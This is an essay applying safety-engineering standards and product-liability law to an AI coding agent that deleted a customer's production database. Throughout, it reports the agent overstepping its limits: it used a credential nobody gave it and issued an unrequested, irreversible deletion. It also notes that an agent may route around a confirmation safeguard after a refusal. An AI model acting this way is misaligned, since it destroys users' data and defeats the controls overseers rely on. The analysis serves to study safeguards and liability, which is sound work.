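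Each of those 10,000 events would be in-specification behaviour, even if it injured someone. This is a clear case in engineering of a harmful output that a product's maker expected and accepted. The acceptance isn't permanent, though. A new clause in the 2022 edition requires the developer to monitor and evaluate incidents after the car goes on sale. Once the crash at the bridge comes to light, the developer has to count that scenario as known and hazardous.

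The right level of strictness for the criterion is partly a philosophical question. TR 5469 mentions several approaches, including ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") and GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "overall at least as good". GAMAB resembles OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor. If the predecessor was bad, a fixed criterion derived from accident statistics would be stricter than GAMAB.

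### Extending the standards to machine learning

ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, and ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision. TR 5469, published in 2024, is more general. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements, according to the certification company Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods that engineers can identify. For Class III, no known methods were sufficient when the report came out. One product can contain more than one class. For example, the ordinary code that runs a neural network may belong to Class I, while the network itself more likely belongs to Class II or III. TR 5469 doesn't classify language-model agents specifically, but an agent that takes free-form instructions and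 can run almost any command looks more like Class III.

The main obstacle is the missing specification. TR 5469 explains that in machine learning, the choice of training data partly replaces a formal statement of what the system should do. Reviewers therefore can't trace individual requirements to individual behaviours. Developers also can't easily correct one behaviour without affecting others. For example, training examples added to stop an agent from deleting volumes may change how it handles a rule about payments. In conventional safety engineering, each risk has its own countermeasure, which engineers can usually check separately.

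ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. They registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* as a project in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026, two weeks before the PocketOS deletion.

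ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, adapts the methods of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle components that learn from data. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires the developer to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600 doesn't set a general limit on failures, so the developer has to propose and defend one.

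### An agent that breaks a rule once in 10,000 runs

None of these documents was written for coding agents, and they apply to them only loosely. Functional safety is mainly about injury and damage to health, property or the environment, and it is debatable whether a customer database counts as property in this sense. Engineers have already extended the idea to assets, though. Lundteigen and Rausand note that the process industry uses a similar scheme of levels to protect them.

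In the SIL table's column for functions needed at most once a year, a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 sits on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, the two strictest levels. A company's agent that does ten runs an hour is used far more often than that, and at the same violation rate it breaks the rule about once every 1,000 hours. Even if only one violation in ten were dangerous, the rate of dangerous violations would be ten times the hourly limit for SIL 1.

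Under IEC 61508, the violation has to be a systematic failure, because no hardware failed. It meets part of the definition, since only a change to the design would prevent it, and moving the model to a new server wouldn't help. But it is hard to call the failure "deterministic" when the same input can lead to a violation in one run and not in the next. An engineer can make the violation fit by counting the sampler's random numbers as part of the input. TR 5469 seems to take a similar view when it describes AI outputs as apparently probabilistic "although the algorithm itself is deterministic". This is technically correct but not much use, because a design review can't identify which random numbers will lead the model to delete a database.

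"Functional insufficiency" is a better description, because the model behaves as its training shaped it and in some situations that isn't good enough. An agent's developer can also use the remedies in ISO 21448, such as searching for bad situations, restricting the function and monitoring it in use. Under ISO 26262, an engineer would look for a fault that probably isn't there, even though Cursor presumably intended its agent never to delete a customer's data unasked, and the deletion was in that sense a departure from the intended function.

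The harder part is the triggering condition. In ISO 21448 it is a feature of the situation, like the low sun. An agent's violation may have a trigger of that kind, or it may be an unlucky draw in a perfectly ordinary session. The difference shows up if the developer makes the model decide twice, with independent draws, and runs a command only when both decisions agree. Three hypothetical agents all break the rule in 1 run out of 10,000 when they decide once:

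| Where the violations come from | Rate when two draws must agree |
| --- | --- |
| Every run has a 1 in 10,000 chance | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 run in 1,000 has a 10% chance, the rest none | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 run in 10,000 makes the violation certain | 1 in 10,000 |

A second draw helps the agent with evenly spread violations for the same reason that duplicate valves help against random hardware failures. Its violations behave statistically like hardware failures, even though IEC 61508 classifies all software failures as systematic. A second draw doesn't help the agent that always fails in a rare situation, just as a second copy of a program doesn't help when both copies have the same bug. That agent has an ordinary functional insufficiency, and the rare situation is its triggering condition.

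Real agents probably fail in a mixture of the ways that the standards treat separately, so a language model doesn't seem to need a new category of failure. But the violation rate alone doesn't show how much each category contributes. A developer could estimate this by rerunning the sessions that went wrong. At PocketOS, the credential mismatch and the stray token look like a triggering condition, though without reruns nobody outside the companies can tell how strong it was.

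### Why the triggers are hard to list

A car's developer can limit the search for triggering conditions to the car's operational design domain, meaning the conditions it was designed for, such as motorways in daylight. Within that domain, engineers can describe a scene by a list of factors like weather, road shape and traffic. The list gives them a defined set of combinations to search, though they have to group and sample these because even 20 factors with two values each give about a million.

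A coding agent has no such list. Its situation is the text it reads in files, error messages and tool descriptions, and people write new text all the time. Users also write new rules, which the agent can break in new ways. Most of the circumstances at PocketOS were unremarkable on their own. Credentials often fail, developers leave tokens in odd files, and cloud services have commands that delete volumes. A safety team could have listed "the agent finds a credential nobody gave it" as a hazard, and should after April 2026, but it would still have had to guess which of many similar combinations of circumstances mattered.

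The danger also may not be visible in the command. A call to delete a volume is correct if the volume holds discarded test data and disastrous if it holds customers' bookings. A car's developer has a related problem with bridges and lorries, but a lorry in the road is an obstacle whoever owns it. The right action for an agent can depend on what a company uses a volume for, and that may not be recorded anywhere the agent can read.

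ISO 21448's other measures, which include functional restrictions and handing over authority, therefore matter more for agents than the list does. For PocketOS, a restriction could have been a token that worked only in staging, and handing over authority would have meant that the agent stopped to ask Crane. With a staging-only token, the developer doesn't need to know every reason an agent might try to delete production data.

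### What a separate safeguard changes

TR 5469 allows for a "supervisor", a separate function that validates or approves an AI system's decisions. For a coding agent it could be a short program that holds every command to delete production data until a person confirms it. The agent's violations then become demands on the safeguard. If $r$ is the rate at which the agent issues destructive commands and $q$ is the share of those commands that get past the safeguard, the rate of losses is

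$$r \times q$$

If a company's agents do 10,000 runs a day and issue one destructive command per 10,000 runs, the company would lose about one database a day without a safeguard. With a safeguard that misses one in 1,000 of these commands, it would lose one about every 1,000 days. To match that without the safeguard, the model would have to issue only one destructive command per 10 million runs, and that rate would be hard to demonstrate.

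The safeguard is also much easier to assess. It is ordinary software with a short specification, so engineers can use the existing standards. TR 5469 has a usage level for AI that isn't part of a safety function but affects how often the equipment needs one. This describes the agent's new position fairly well. Another level covers AI that can't affect the safety function at all, for example because it is sandboxed. At that level, the existing standards are enough even for Class III technology.

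The multiplication is accurate only if $q$ is. The safeguard is deterministic, so it stops every command its programmers anticipated and misses all others, rather than missing each command with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If it checks commands sent through the cloud provider's API but not those sent directly to the database, $q$ depends on which route the agents take. An agent that tries another route after a refusal will find the gap more often than random testing suggests. For instance, GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to turn to outside tools could make $q$ larger.

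Human supervisors can also make mistakes. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't notice black ice, can't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. A developer who has approved 200 harmless commands may approve the next one without reading it.

Only the model applied the rules in the PocketOS agent's prompt, so they were not a separate safeguard. IEC 61508 recognises an order of priority for reducing risk: inherently safe design first, then protective devices, and last, information for users. A token that could not delete volumes would belong to the first step, and a confirmation check would belong to the second. Railway's warning that deletion was permanent belongs to the third.

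Although Railway's API is not stochastic, it can also be described in ISO's terms as having an insufficiency of specification, because its documentation allowed the immediate deletion.

### What courts do with technical standards

Following a standard such as ISO 21448 or UL 4600 rarely settles whether a product is defective under tort law, which covers civil wrongs including negligence and product liability. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, examined 107 US cases in which courts discussed industry standards. Courts almost never treated compliance as conclusive, and noncompliance was rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Courts mostly treated standards as evidence, often presented by an expert witness who used one to explain what a competent engineer would have done.

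The sample isn't comprehensive, and Hurwitz and Lu drafted their analysis partly with ChatGPT before revising it. Individual citations need checking because at least one footnote is garbled, and a Pennsylvania case, *Estate of Hicks*, later appears as a Michigan case against a different company. The main finding is still credible because it is consistent with the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law. Under the Restatement, even compliance with a safety statute or regulation doesn't rule out a design defect. Violating one makes the design defective with respect to the risks it addresses, but ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law adopts them.

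States differ on whether a jury should hear that a product complied with safety standards. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania excluded this evidence from strict liability cases about design because it shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. California admits evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing what an alternative design would cost. Michigan presumes in some cases that there is no liability for a product that met the relevant federal standard, though the injured person can rebut this.

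*Private Standards as Swords and Shields for Autonomous Vehicles* (Avraham, 2026), a review on the legal site JOTWELL, discusses an article on autonomous vehicles by the legal scholar Gary Marchant. Marchant expects private standards to become the real baseline for reasonable care. He argues that compliance should partly protect a manufacturer, especially against punitive damages, and that noncompliance should support an injured person's case without deciding it. His argument is about how much weight standards should have, and it is compatible with courts treating compliance as evidence.

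In a case like PocketOS, the parties would first argue about which standard applies to Anthropic, Cursor or Railway, since ISO 21448 is for carmakers. Hurwitz and Lu found that when no standard fits exactly, courts sometimes let an expert use an "equivalent" one and leave the jury to decide how much weight to give it. They expect many such arguments about AI.

The date of a standard also affects what it can prove. In *Sappington v. Skyjack*, a case about an industrial lift, a court allowed an expert to use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, a 1975 standard could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. A final version of TS 22440 might therefore help show that a safeguard was feasible in April 2026, but not that Cursor or Railway should have known about it then.

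The weight courts give a standard also depends on the type of defect. In disputes about warnings, a voluntary standard can serve as a benchmark for a good warning. For a design defect, a standard may help show whether the product was reasonably safe or whether an alternative was feasible. But in *Church Insurance v. Trippe*, a federal court in New York found industry standards largely irrelevant to a manufacturing defect, because the test for that defect compares the product with the maker's own design.

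## Is one bad output a manufacturing defect?

The US test for a manufacturing defect compares a product with its maker's own design. Under section 2(a) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a product has this defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing it. A bottler with excellent machines and inspectors still has to pay when one cracked bottle gets through, explodes and injures someone. The injured person doesn't have to show that the bottler was careless or propose a better design.

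Someone in Jer Crane's position would therefore want the PocketOS deletion to count as a manufacturing defect, because Anthropic's and Cursor's testing would then be no defence and Crane wouldn't need to explain how to build a safer agent. But the rule compares a product with its design, and with a language model the product could be either the single output or the whole model.

### The output as the unit

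The argument that the deletion is like a cracked bottle goes roughly as follows:

1. Customers use a model's outputs, and it is an output that harms them. A file of weights that nobody runs can't delete anything.
2. The maker produces outputs in huge numbers by a repeatable process, as a factory produces bottles.
3. The maker intends those outputs to have certain properties, such as obeying the user's instructions.
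4. Most outputs have those properties, but the harmful one doesn't.
5. The harmful output therefore departs from its intended design, and the maker's care in training and testing is irrelevant.

The comparison with a factory is fairly good for a hosted model. Anthropic keeps the weights of Claude Opus 4.6 to itself, and customers receive text and commands. Developers also commonly charge for hosted models by the token, which is more like selling bottles than a bottling machine.

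The weak point is the intended design, because "obeys the user's instructions" is an aim, not a measurable specification like the thickness of a bottle's glass. If missing an aim were enough, almost any disappointing result would be a manufacturing defect. The maker of a sleeping pill intends everyone who takes it to sleep, but a pill with the right dose of the right drug isn't badly made just because one patient stays awake.

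A claimant could look for a more specific design in the vendor's system prompt. A reviewer can usually tell, for example, whether a command breaks the prompt's rule against destructive git commands. That wouldn't help Crane much, because the rule's wording didn't cover the deletion.

### The weights as the unit

The opposing argument is that the product is the weights together with the sampler. Everyone who uses Opus 4.6 gets outputs from the same weights, and copying a file doesn't introduce small variations as a glass furnace does. The maker also chose to have the program draw its outputs at random. If the resulting distribution gives some probability to a destructive command, the maker built a model that can produce one, even if nobody wanted it to. On this view, a single bad command is no more a manufacturing defect than a die landing on one, and too high a chance of bad commands is a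 design flaw that every copy shares.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also places model misbehaviour outside manufacturing defects, because lawyers generally understand a manufacturing defect as a flaw in the construction of a particular product, not in the whole product line. Ramakrishnan's examples, taken from the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld's work on self-driving cars, include contaminated materials, faulty assembly and bad packaging. A model that behaves badly because of its training doesn't fit any of these.

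Ramakrishnan thinks one of the reasons for the manufacturing defect rule also applies to AI. Courts adopted strict liability for such defects partly to spare injured people the expense of proving carelessness when a product had clearly malfunctioned. Someone harmed by an egregious model malfunction faces the same expense. But Ramakrishnan suggests that strict liability in these cases would be liability for a design defect, and prefers to solve the problem within negligence law.

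An AI product can still have an ordinary manufacturing defect. In *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a paper on Australian law, Nguyen (2026) gives the example of an interrupted download that leaves one copy of a program improperly installed. Nguyen says such defects are rare in AI because copies of software vary so little. For a hosted model, the equivalent might be a server that has loaded a damaged copy of the weights.

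Engineers could test whether a copy of a model is damaged by giving the same input to that copy and to a good one, then comparing the scores each computes before the sampler draws a token. The scores should agree except for small rounding differences. If they do, and the sampler is working, the copy matches its design, however bad the output was. Nothing public suggests that a damaged copy of Opus 4.6 deleted the PocketOS database.

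A third possibility is to treat training as the manufacturing process. The behaviour document would be the design, and the weights would be a single badly made product that the developer copied for everyone. Similarly, if a factory mixes the wrong glass for a whole day, it makes thousands of identical bottles that all depart from their design. OpenAI calls training that contradicts its Model Spec a serious bug, and such training would be the closest match to this kind of defect.

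But developers test the weights before release, learn roughly how often the model breaks instructions, and sell access to it anyway. A bottler who measured the weak bottles and still sold them has arguably adopted a weaker design. Treating training as manufacture therefore works best for a tendency that the developer's tests missed, and even then it conflicts with Ramakrishnan's definition, which excludes flaws in an entire product line.

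English and European courts have heard very similar arguments about products whose makers knew that some would fail. They applied the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which the 2024 directive replaces, rather than section 2(a). Under the 1985 directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. These decisions don't bind US courts, but they are a good test of whether the argument about units can decide a real case.

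### Blood with a known rate of infection

In *A v National Blood Authority*, 114 people claimed compensation because they had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products after 1 March 1988. Blood services had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood carried the infection, and thought the share in the UK was between 1% and 3%. For much of the period they had no direct test for the virus, and routine screening began in the UK only in September 1991.

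The claimants argued that their infected bags were what Americans call lemons, since about 99 bags in 100 were clean, as the blood service intended. The blood service replied that blood is a natural raw material and all of it carries the risk of infection, so an infected bag was a result of the process working as designed. It argued that any defect was therefore a design defect.

The judge in *A and Others and The National Blood Authority and Others*, Burton (2001), agreed with the claimants. Burton called the idea that all the bags were equally defective because all carried the risk "a very philosophical approach". That idea would apply just as well to one tyre in a million that fails because of an occasional weakness in the rubber. Burton focused instead on the use of the bag, since one bag in a hundred would cause harm and the other 99 would not.

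Burton called the infected bag a "non-standard product", meaning less safe than the product the maker intended. He compared a product that caused injury with others of the same type or series from the same producer. If only that product has the harmful characteristic, it is non-standard. He saw no need to decide whether a US lawyer would call the infection a manufacturing or a design defect, although he thought academic opinion favoured manufacturing.

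At PocketOS, the harmful characteristic would be a command to delete a volume that nobody had asked the agent to delete. Almost all coding agents' outputs lack it, so the deletion is non-standard if each output counts as a unit. Burton's reply to the blood service also works against the die analogy. The customer bears the consequences of the output the sampler draws, even though all the outputs may have carried the same risk beforehand.

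US courts disagreed about whether suppliers of infected blood were strictly liable. Burton mentions that the Supreme Court of Illinois held a supplier strictly liable in *Cunningham v McNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), although the infection was unavoidable. Courts in many other states, including New Jersey, refused to. Most states then passed "blood-shield" statutes that gave blood banks immunity. The legislatures settled the matter as public policy, without having to decide what kind of defect an infected bag of blood has. They could do the same for AI developers, either by granting them immunity or by making them liable.

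### What the public knew about the risk

Burton didn't treat an infected bag as defective just because it was non-standard. He also asked whether the public accepted that some bags would be infected. Doctors knew about the risk, but they hadn't generally told patients, and the blood service had issued no warnings. Burton concluded that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and that even patients who had heard of the problem weren't expecting, or entitled to expect, "a form of Russian roulette". Public acceptance would require at least publicity, and probably express warnings. Even those might not be enough, because the directive didn't let producers escape liability through a waiver.

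A very low failure rate doesn't help the producer much under this reasoning. In a 1999 case described by Burton, a patient contracted HIV from screened blood. The donor had caught the virus so recently that the test couldn't detect it. The blood service put the chance of this at one in a million and had followed the official guidance. The County Court of Amsterdam still found the blood defective, partly because the public did not generally know about the small remaining risk.

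People are less likely to know about a rare failure than a common one, so a developer that greatly reduces its model's violation rate might find it harder to argue that the public has accepted the remaining violations. This is slightly perverse, though the developer would also face far fewer claims.

By 2026, most chatbot users probably know that chatbots get facts wrong. It is less clear whether people know that a coding agent may find a credential nobody gave it and delete something with it. System cards describe some of these tendencies, but few customers read these cards, which resemble the medical literature that Burton disregarded. A general notice that a model "can make mistakes" probably wouldn't be enough either, because Burton thought a warning about a non-standard product would have to point out the risk of deviation from the norm. For an agent, the warning would have to state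 clearly that it will sometimes break the rules its user has set.

The condom case, *Richardson v LRC Products*, is harder to use. The end of a condom came off during sex and the claimant became pregnant. The judge, Ian Kennedy, accepted that users expect a condom not to fail, but rejected the claim. Burton found the decision unclear. As Burton read it, Kennedy never asked whether users were entitled to that expectation, and couldn't identify a harmful characteristic that had arisen in the factory or anywhere else. Burton couldn't tell whether Kennedy also thought the couple had misused the condom.

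On that reading, the claimant lost for lack of proof, and the decision doesn't establish that courts tolerate a known failure rate. Its relevance to an instruction violation depends on what counts as the product. If the output is the product, Crane can point directly to the harmful characteristic, because Railway confirms that the agent sent the deletion command. If the model is the product, the deletion is more like the burst condom, the event that did the damage, and the claimant still has to show what flaw in the model caused it.

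### Whether the maker could have avoided the harm

Burton refused to consider whether the blood service could have prevented the infections, what precautions would have cost or, for the most part, how the product benefited society. After roughly 20 days of evidence on what a blood service could legitimately have done, he decided that this was an inquiry into fault, which the directive was meant to remove. The service's obligation to supply blood made no difference. A producer that knows of a risk and keeps supplying the product does so, in Burton's words, "at his own risk". AI developers are in a weaker position than the blood service on this point, since they can hold a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

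Germany's Federal Supreme Court took a similar view in 1995, in a case that Burton discusses. A mineral water bottle exploded because of a hairline crack that the factory had missed despite seven inspections and the latest technology. The court held that the difficulty of finding such cracks doesn't change what consumers expect of a bottle. Under the same reasoning, a developer whose model violated an instruction would have no defence in arguing that nobody knows how to train a model that always follows instructions.

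However, *A v National Blood Authority* is weaker authority on unavoidable harm than it first appears. According to the headnote of the law report (*A and others v National Blood Authority and another*, High Court, 2001), Burton also found that the blood service could have prevented or materially reduced the infections but didn't. The claimants would therefore have won even if avoidability had counted. No higher court reviewed the reasoning, because the government chose not to put the claimants through more uncertainty by appealing (Hansard, 2001).

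Fifteen years later, another High Court judge took a different approach. Anthony Wilkes had received an artificial hip in January 2007, and its steel stem broke three years later. The claim focused on a machined thread around the stem's neck, which was part of the design. The thread was meant to spread the stress in ceramic heads, which might otherwise break. Wilkes's implant had a metal head, so it didn't need the thread but was still exposed to any weakness the thread caused.

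In *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited*, Hickinbottom (2016) held that the stem was not defective. He described safety in medicine as "inherently and necessarily a relative concept", because every medical device carries some risk and regulators compare the risks with the benefits. A device can be acceptable overall even though it harms some patients. A note on the case by Crown Office Chambers (2016), the winning barrister's chambers, described the decision as a departure from *A v National Blood Authority*. McAdams (2017), in *Product liability revisited*, welcomed the decision as a practical way forward.

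An agent's readiness to act without asking is the same kind of compromise. It helps users who want a long job finished overnight, but Crane probably would not have minded being asked. Under Hickinbottom's approach, a court could consider this tendency's effects across all users and sessions, which in practice treats the model as the unit.

This doesn't always help the maker, because a court that compares risks with benefits may naturally ask whether an easy precaution would have reduced the risk. The blood service had no direct test for much of the period, and no engineer can make a hip stem that never breaks. But a vendor can make an agent wait for confirmation before it deletes a production volume, and a host can keep deleted volumes recoverable, as Railway now does. An AI company might therefore prefer Burton's rule against discussing avoidability, even though the blood service lost under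 it.

DePuy also had better evidence about its product than an AI developer is likely to have. The relevant standard required a stem to survive 5 million loading cycles at up to 2.3 kilonewtons. DePuy tested six stems at up to 3.3 kilonewtons, two of them for 10 million cycles, and none broke. Six successes alone would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%, but the heavier loads make the test much more informative. Engineers understand how steel responds to repeated loads, and a stem that survives a heavy load should survive a lighter one. Nobody has a comparable scale for prompts, and an agent that behaves well in a very difficult session may still delete something in an easy one.

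### Comparing one product with others

In 2018, Mrs Justice Andrews decided a much larger case about DePuy's hips, *Gee v DePuy*. The 312 claimants had received hips in which a metal head moved against a metal liner. These parts shed tiny particles as they wore, and each claimant said a reaction to the particles had damaged the surrounding tissue and made them need another operation. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that Andrews followed *Wilkes* and held that judges don't have to sort products into fixed categories and may consider all the circumstances.

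The claimants mainly argued that the tendency to shed metal was itself a defect. Andrews rejected this, according to the court's press summary, *Colin Gee and others -v- Depuy International Limited* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2018). The tendency was inherent in metal-on-metal hips, and the recorded number of bad reactions didn't make it a defect. Kennedys, DePuy's solicitors, point out that every type of hip implant loses material through wear, so the claimants' reasoning could have made all of them defective.

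The claimants argued in the alternative that DePuy's hip was worse than others. Andrews was not persuaded, on the balance of probabilities, that it was materially more likely than a comparable hip to fail within ten years, so she did not find the "abnormal risk" they alleged. She also found that four of the six people whose claims she examined in detail had not had a reaction to metal debris.

*Gee* is probably the most useful of these cases for an AI developer. All current language models break some instructions, so a developer could argue that occasional violations are an inherent result of ordinary use, like the metal debris in *Gee*. The claimant would then need to show that this model breaks instructions abnormally often compared with other models on the market when it was released.

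That could be difficult to prove for rare violations. Suppose one model breaks a rule in 1 run out of 10,000 and another in 2. If an expert tests each in 10,000 independent runs, the worse model will show no more violations than the better one about 39% of the time. Much larger tests would separate them more reliably, but they would need to resemble customers' actual sessions with the agents.

However, a violation resembles wear debris only if the product is the model, which produces a few violations over millions of sessions. If each output is considered separately, a violation is closer to an infected bag, because every metal-on-metal hip sheds particles, whereas most sessions with a coding agent don't contain an unrequested deletion.

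Three years before *Gee*, the EU Court of Justice decided in *Boston Scientific* when a product is defective because of the group it belongs to. The case concerned pacemakers and an implantable defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. *Defective Products* (West, 2015) explains the fear that the pacemakers' batteries would run down too early and the devices would stop working. German health insurers wanted Boston Scientific to pay for replacing devices, although nobody had shown that the particular devices the surgeons removed were faulty.

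The court ruled that if products from the same group or production series have a potential defect, they can all be classified as defective without proof that the individual product has it. It based this on the devices' "abnormal potential for damage" and on the vulnerability of the patients, who were entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety. *Don't skip a beat*, by Sanchez-Graells, quotes the main passages. The law firm Hunton criticised the ruling because its broad wording could apply to every product, including those that nobody's life depends on.

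The blood service had argued that no bag was defective because every bag carried the same risk. After *Boston Scientific*, a claimant can use a shared risk to argue that every unit is defective, if the risk is abnormal. This argument fits language models well because all copies of a model share the same weights. If Opus 4.6 had an abnormal tendency to delete things, every copy could be defective, including one whose user had never seen a bad command, so Crane wouldn't need to argue that a single output is a product.

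It remains difficult to say what counts as abnormal for a coding agent. A court would probably accept a higher failure rate for an agent than for a pacemaker, because a software company can limit the agent's access and keep separate backups, while a patient can't easily check or replace a pacemaker.

### Where an output differs from a bag of blood

A bag of infected blood is already a finished product, and dangerous to any recipient, before anyone chooses the patient. The command that deleted the PocketOS database was never a finished product in that sense, because it didn't exist until the model had processed a task, an error message and a file containing a token. Unlike the patient, who adds nothing to the blood, Crane and his company supplied much of the text that led to the deletion, though this doesn't make the deletion Crane's fault.

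This causes a timing problem. US law assesses a product at sale or distribution, and the 1985 directive assesses it when the producer puts it into circulation. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the weights existed but the deletion command didn't. Crane could reply that a hosted model makes and delivers each output at the same moment, so the command was already wrong when it reached the customer. That reply wouldn't work for a model that customers download, since the developer supplies only the weights and the customer's computer produces the output. The same command from the same weights would then count as a defective unit only if the model was hosted.

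The more an output resembles an item the developer makes to order, the more the arrangement resembles a service. Nguyen cites the scholar Kostina Prifti, who regards AI systems as services partly because their results vary. Australia's product liability law covers only goods, though it counts software as goods. Ramakrishnan describes the status of AI models and other software in the United States as unsettled. A claimant who persuades a court that each output is a separate unit may therefore find it harder to show that there was a product at all.

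Because outputs depend on the prompt, it is also unclear which ones to compare. For a bag of blood, the obvious series was the other bags. For an agent, the series could be all its sessions or only those with the same input. Suppose an agent encounters both a broken credential and a stray token in 1 session out of 1,000, deletes a volume in 80% of those sessions, and never deletes one otherwise. Deletions then occur in 0.08% of all sessions, so each one looks like a rare exception, as an infected bag was. But deletion is the normal result in sessions with both the broken credential and the stray token, so within that series the exceptions are the sessions in which the agent stops to ask.

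The second comparison seems fairer because its outputs start from the same conditions and differ only in what the sampler drew. On that basis, the deletion in this example is a flaw in the model, although it would look rare in the developer's overall statistics. A deletion that occurred only once in 100,000 reruns of the same input would be much more like the infected bag, so it could be defective under Burton's approach. It still wouldn't fit section 2(a) well, because the maker designed the model to draw from a distribution that included it.

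## Inferring a defect from the accident itself

In US law, the malfunction doctrine sometimes lets a claimant prove that a product was defective without showing what was wrong with it. If a new coffee maker catches fire and burns up, nobody can examine its wiring afterwards, but a jury may infer a defect because sound coffee makers rarely catch fire. The doctrine could help someone in Jer Crane's position, because nobody has identified a flaw in Claude Opus 4.6 that led to the PocketOS deletion.

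The difficulty is deciding what counts as a malfunction. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* that the current US definition would make developers pay for every failure of an AI safeguard, and that courts should replace that definition.

### What the claimant has to show

The doctrine is in section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which Judge Porter quotes in full in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026), a federal appeals decision from the Third Circuit. A jury may infer that a defect present at the time of sale caused the harm if the incident "was of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and was not "solely the result of causes other than product defect". The claimant doesn't have to identify the defect but must still prove the rest of the case, including the losses. Evidence can include similar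 accidents with the same product and an expert's reasons for ruling out other causes.

The doctrine grew out of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule from negligence law. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man walking past. The man had no way to find out how it fell, so the court let the jury infer that the warehouse owner had been careless. Section 3 applies similar reasoning to defects. But the barrel was still under the owner's control when it fell, whereas a product has usually left the factory long before the accident. The jury therefore has to infer both that a defect caused the accident and that the defect was there when the product left the maker.

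Courts accept the second inference most readily for new products. In *Allstate v. Hamilton Beach* (2007), a court let a jury consider an unspecified defect in the power cord of a coffee maker that its owner had used once. In *Ford v. Ridgway* (2004), the Supreme Court of Texas refused to let a jury decide a similar claim involving a two-year-old vehicle that had covered about 54,000 miles and been through several owners and repairs.

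Millentine Coates had an even older car, a 2002 Ford Explorer. She was driving it in 2016 when, by her account, the airbags went off for no reason and she crashed into a hillside. The module that controls the airbags had recorded neither the deployment nor the crash. Her expert found old fault codes in it that he called "very suspicious", but couldn't say that any of them had set off the airbags. He proposed taking the module apart, but nobody did. The Third Circuit held that she couldn't use section 3 because she still had the car and could have looked for the defect. Courts disagree about this limit, and some have applied the doctrine to products that were available for inspection. The Third Circuit also said that the car's age, mileage and repairs would have defeated her claim anyway.

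### Why identical copies weaken the inference

The inference works for coffee makers because a production run contains both sound and defective units. Suppose 1 coffee maker in 100,000 has a faulty cord, half of the faulty ones catch fire, and a sound one catches fire once in 10 million. A run of 10 million will produce about 50 fires from faulty cords and 1 from a sound machine. About 98% of the fires come from a defect, so a fire is good evidence that the machine was defective.

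Copies of a language model share the same weights, so the deletion isn't evidence that Crane got a bad copy. It might mean the whole model is worse than it should be, but even a good model will delete something now and then over millions of sessions, so one deletion is weak evidence of that. The jury would need to know how often the model deletes things and how often is too often, and the doctrine was supposed to spare the claimant from having to prove such things.

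In some ways the doctrine suits a hosted model better than a car. Anthropic still controls the weights, which don't wear out, and no previous owner or mechanic could have damaged them. But the limit on inspection could hurt Crane's case. The weights presumably still exist, so a court that followed *Coates* might expect him to have an expert examine them. Reading the weights directly would be pointless, but the expert could rerun the session many times if the companies had kept its full input. If they hadn't, Crane could argue that the crucial evidence was lost through no fault of his own.

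### A risk listed in the manual

The doctrine is also hard to apply to harms that users already know about. Linda Black suffered second-degree burns on her back during electrotherapy, and the clinic's staff threw away the electrode pads. Her therapist said that in close to 300,000 treatments over 19 years, he had never burned a patient until he used pads from that lot, which had also burned three others. The Idaho Supreme Court still held in *Black v. DJO Global, Inc* (2021) that a jury could not infer a malfunction. The stimulator's manual mentioned reports of burns beneath the electrodes, and Black didn't dispute that burns were a known side effect. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the decision covers any known risk that can occur even when a product performs as intended.

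The court's reasoning seems too quick. Good pads may sometimes burn people, but that doesn't explain four burns from one lot after so many treatments without any. If the therapist's figures were right, a bad lot was a likely explanation. The judges had doubts about the therapist's statement, and the lower court had found evidence that the clinic misused the pads, but Black didn't lose for either of those reasons.

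Under the same reasoning, an AI developer could block the inference by disclosing that agents sometimes delete data. The manual in *Black* didn't include the frequency of burns, so the developer might not have to disclose a rate either. Even if its agent deleted data 50 times as often as a competitor's, the deletions would still be a known risk.

### The perfection tax

Geistfeld's argument begins with Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which launched strict product liability in the United States and judged products by what consumers expected. Lawyers widely assume that its drafters had manufacturing defects in mind. According to Geistfeld, the Third Restatement relies on that assumption. It defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, and so from what the manufacturer manifestly intended. Because nearly all malfunctions of physical goods come from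 manufacturing defects, it also treats a malfunction as a departure from that intent.

This causes no trouble for an airbag. The manufacturer intends it to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. If a passenger is hurt in a collision that doesn't reach those triggers, the airbag has done what its maker intended and hasn't malfunctioned. (The airbags in *Coates* would have malfunctioned even on this definition, if they really went off without a trigger.)

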